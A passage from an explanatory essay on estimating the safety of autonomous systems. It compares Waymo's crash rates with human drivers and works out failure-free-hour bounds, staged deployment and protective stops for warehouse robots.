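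Unreported crashes matter more. Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably biases those comparisons somewhat against its own cars.

The choice of area has an even larger effect. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, which gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues got 1.27 using police-reported crashes across the whole urban area, without correcting for unreported ones. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, since dense districts have more crashes, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on that weighting. Even in an unfair comparison, between Waymo's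 own overall rate of 0.67 and the IIHS human rate of 1.49, Waymo's rate is 55% lower. Waymo's cars therefore do seem to have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, at least for these cities and roads.

These comparisons exclude freeways and snow, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". The benchmark also changes over time, as Kalra and Paddock warned. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

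When one group is far larger than the other, nearly all the uncertainty in comparing them comes from the smaller group. Waymo shows this with an earlier dataset of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, where increasing the human mileage beyond 100 million barely changed the interval. The common objection that 271 million miles are negligible beside the trillions that Americans drive is therefore mistaken.

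### Fatal crashes

Waymo's mileage is now 1% short of RAND's 275 million, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries.

The IIHS data give a more suitable human rate than the national average. Human drivers on the roads in that study had 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in its first 50 million miles, but human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's fatal-crash rate would be 2.9 per 100 million miles, above the human rate, if all three of its most severe crashes by June 2026 were fatal, and 1.1, half the human rate, if none of them was.

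Either limit would apply to an average over many software versions. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a first approximation if a conventional safety subsystem keeps the overall failure rate low while the learned parts change. They don't think an apparently steady accident rate is enough to justify the assumption.

Waymo's history fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, because the company gathered this evidence while carrying passengers and sharing the road with pedestrians and other drivers. Waymo calls the crash comparison retrospective and says it uses other methods, including a safety case (a structured argument backed by test results), to decide whether each software release is ready.

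### From miles to robot hours

At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of reported injuries is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nineteen times the warehouse robot's limit for dangerous failures. Waymo's 183 injury crashes come to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at the same speed. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they counted. If the same share applied to the injury crashes, the rate would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, still above the limit. A robot fleet with Waymo's record could be much safer than people and still miss a target based on PL d.

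A robot fleet could in principle accumulate enough hours, but it is harder to establish what an hour of robot operation represents. Waymo's weekly mileage corresponds to about 160,000 hours. A fleet of 4,000 robots, each working 40 hours a week, would match that and reach 3.0 million hours in 19 weeks.

A mile on a city street nearly always brings a car close to other people, but a robot can work a whole shift behind a fence. Operating hours are therefore of little use to an assessor without a record of how long the robot was moving and how often someone was within reach. Tasks also differ, so an hour of carrying empty boxes down an aisle is weak evidence that the robot can safely hand tools to a person. Frequent retraining further divides the record among versions of the policy, as it does for cars.

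The robot also has no obvious human baseline. A driverless car replaces a driver on the same street, and the driver's crash rate can be estimated from police records and traffic surveys. A person who moves boxes mostly risks injuring their own back, whereas the robot endangers the people around it. One could count all injuries per box moved, count only injuries to bystanders, or compare the robot with a forklift, and the result could depend on the choice. Until people agree on a baseline, an absolute target such as 10⁻⁶ per hour is easier to defend.

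Reporting also differs between automated vehicles and robots. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and they can investigate inconsistencies. Reporting mileage is still voluntary, which is why Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. A workplace accident report can document an injury, but it doesn't include the total robot operating hours needed to calculate a rate. If a robot company announces its operating hours, an outsider would still need the number of injuries over the same period and an independent check on both figures.

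The next table gives the most that any such announcement could establish. It assumes that the hours are independent and representative of the operating profile, that the same policy version ran throughout, and that nobody missed a dangerous failure.

| Failure-free hours | 95% bound per hour | Multiple of the warehouse target | Dangerous failures a year at the bound, 100 robots at 4,000 hours each |
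|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 | 120 |
| 100,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 12 |
| 1 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 1.2 |
| 3.0 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.4 |

A large task count can be weak evidence of safety, because short tasks add up to few operating hours. If a company's robots moved 100,000 boxes at one box a minute without hurting anyone, that would be 1,667 hours of operation, and the upper bound on the dangerous-failure rate would be 1,800 times the target.

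### Staged deployment

If nobody can collect enough hours before release, operators can instead release the robot gradually, starting with a few under close supervision and adding more as failure-free hours accumulate. Waymo expanded similarly. According to Teoh and colleagues, its yearly driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and it opened service in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

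The early stages rest on very little evidence. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the 95% bound is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. At that rate, three dangerous failures would be expected in the next 10,000 hours. Doubling any failure-free record gives the same expected number at the bound. To limit that number to 0.1, an operator could extend the record by only a thirtieth at each stage, and would need 174 stages to get from 10,000 hours to 3.0 million.

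An assessor with some justified prior confidence in the robot can draw a stronger conclusion than the bound alone supports. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", a method Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the chance that the system will run without failure over a fixed future period, called the confidence horizon. The operator keeps exposure small at first and expands it as safe operation raises that limit.

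The table applies this idea to the warehouse robot, with a horizon of 10,000 hours for the whole fleet. As before, θ is the assessor's prior probability that the dangerous-failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the rest of the prior is as unfavourable as possible.

| Failure-free hours so far | Expected failures in the next 10,000 hours, at the 95% bound | Chance of none, at least, if θ = 0.9 | Chance of none, at least, if θ = 0.5 |
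|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no bound | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 93% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 97% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 99.5% | 97% |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Confidence about the near future therefore rises long before anyone could show that the robot meets its target. With θ = 0.9, the first 10,000 hours reduce the maximum chance of a dangerous failure in the next 10,000 from 10% to about 3%. But 0.9 is hard to defend for a learned policy without a separate stop. With θ = 0.5, that chance could still be 17% after the first 10,000 hours.

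Staging limits how many people are exposed to an unsafe policy before the operator finds out, but only if the operator then acts. It doesn't make any robot safer. If the operator withdraws a policy at its first dangerous failure, each version causes about one at most, provided that someone notices the failure and the whole fleet stops in time. The limit applies to each version, so failures can still accumulate if a developer retrains after every failure and redeploys at once. At 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per robot-hour, a hundred robots would have one every 33 hours on average.

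### Who bears the early risk

People at the first sites are exposed to the robot when the least is known about it, and customers at later sites benefit from what developers learn in those early hours. On the road, the people exposed include pedestrians who never chose to take part. In a warehouse, they are mostly employees, who may find it hard to refuse to work beside the robot. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, which would spread the financial cost of an injury but not prevent it. They also suggest rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

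Operators can reduce harm by restricting the robot at first. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second has a sixteenth of the energy it has at 1 metre per second, and it needs less distance to stop. Limiting the robot's force makes contact less likely to injure someone, though it doesn't reduce the danger from a dropped load. Keeping people out of the aisle, or running the robot when few people are in the building, reduces the number of encounters.

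Each restriction also weakens the evidence for later operation without it. If limiting access cuts encounters with people from three an hour to 0.3, the robot has only 3,000 encounters in 10,000 hours. If none leads to a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 10⁻³ per encounter. When access returns to normal, at three encounters an hour, that bound becomes 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, ten times what 10,000 unrestricted hours without a dangerous failure would have given. Hours at low speed may not count at all as evidence for full-speed operation, because a faster arm leaves both the policy and the people less time to react.

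A separate protective stop preserves more of this evidence. The robot works at its normal speed with people at their normal distance, so the policy's dangerous mistakes appear in the log as demands on the stop, and most of them injure nobody. The operator can learn the demand rate within a few thousand hours, as long as the log separates demands caused by the policy from stops triggered by a passing worker. If the operator lifts the remaining restrictions one at a time, a rise in demands also shows which restriction was keeping people safe.
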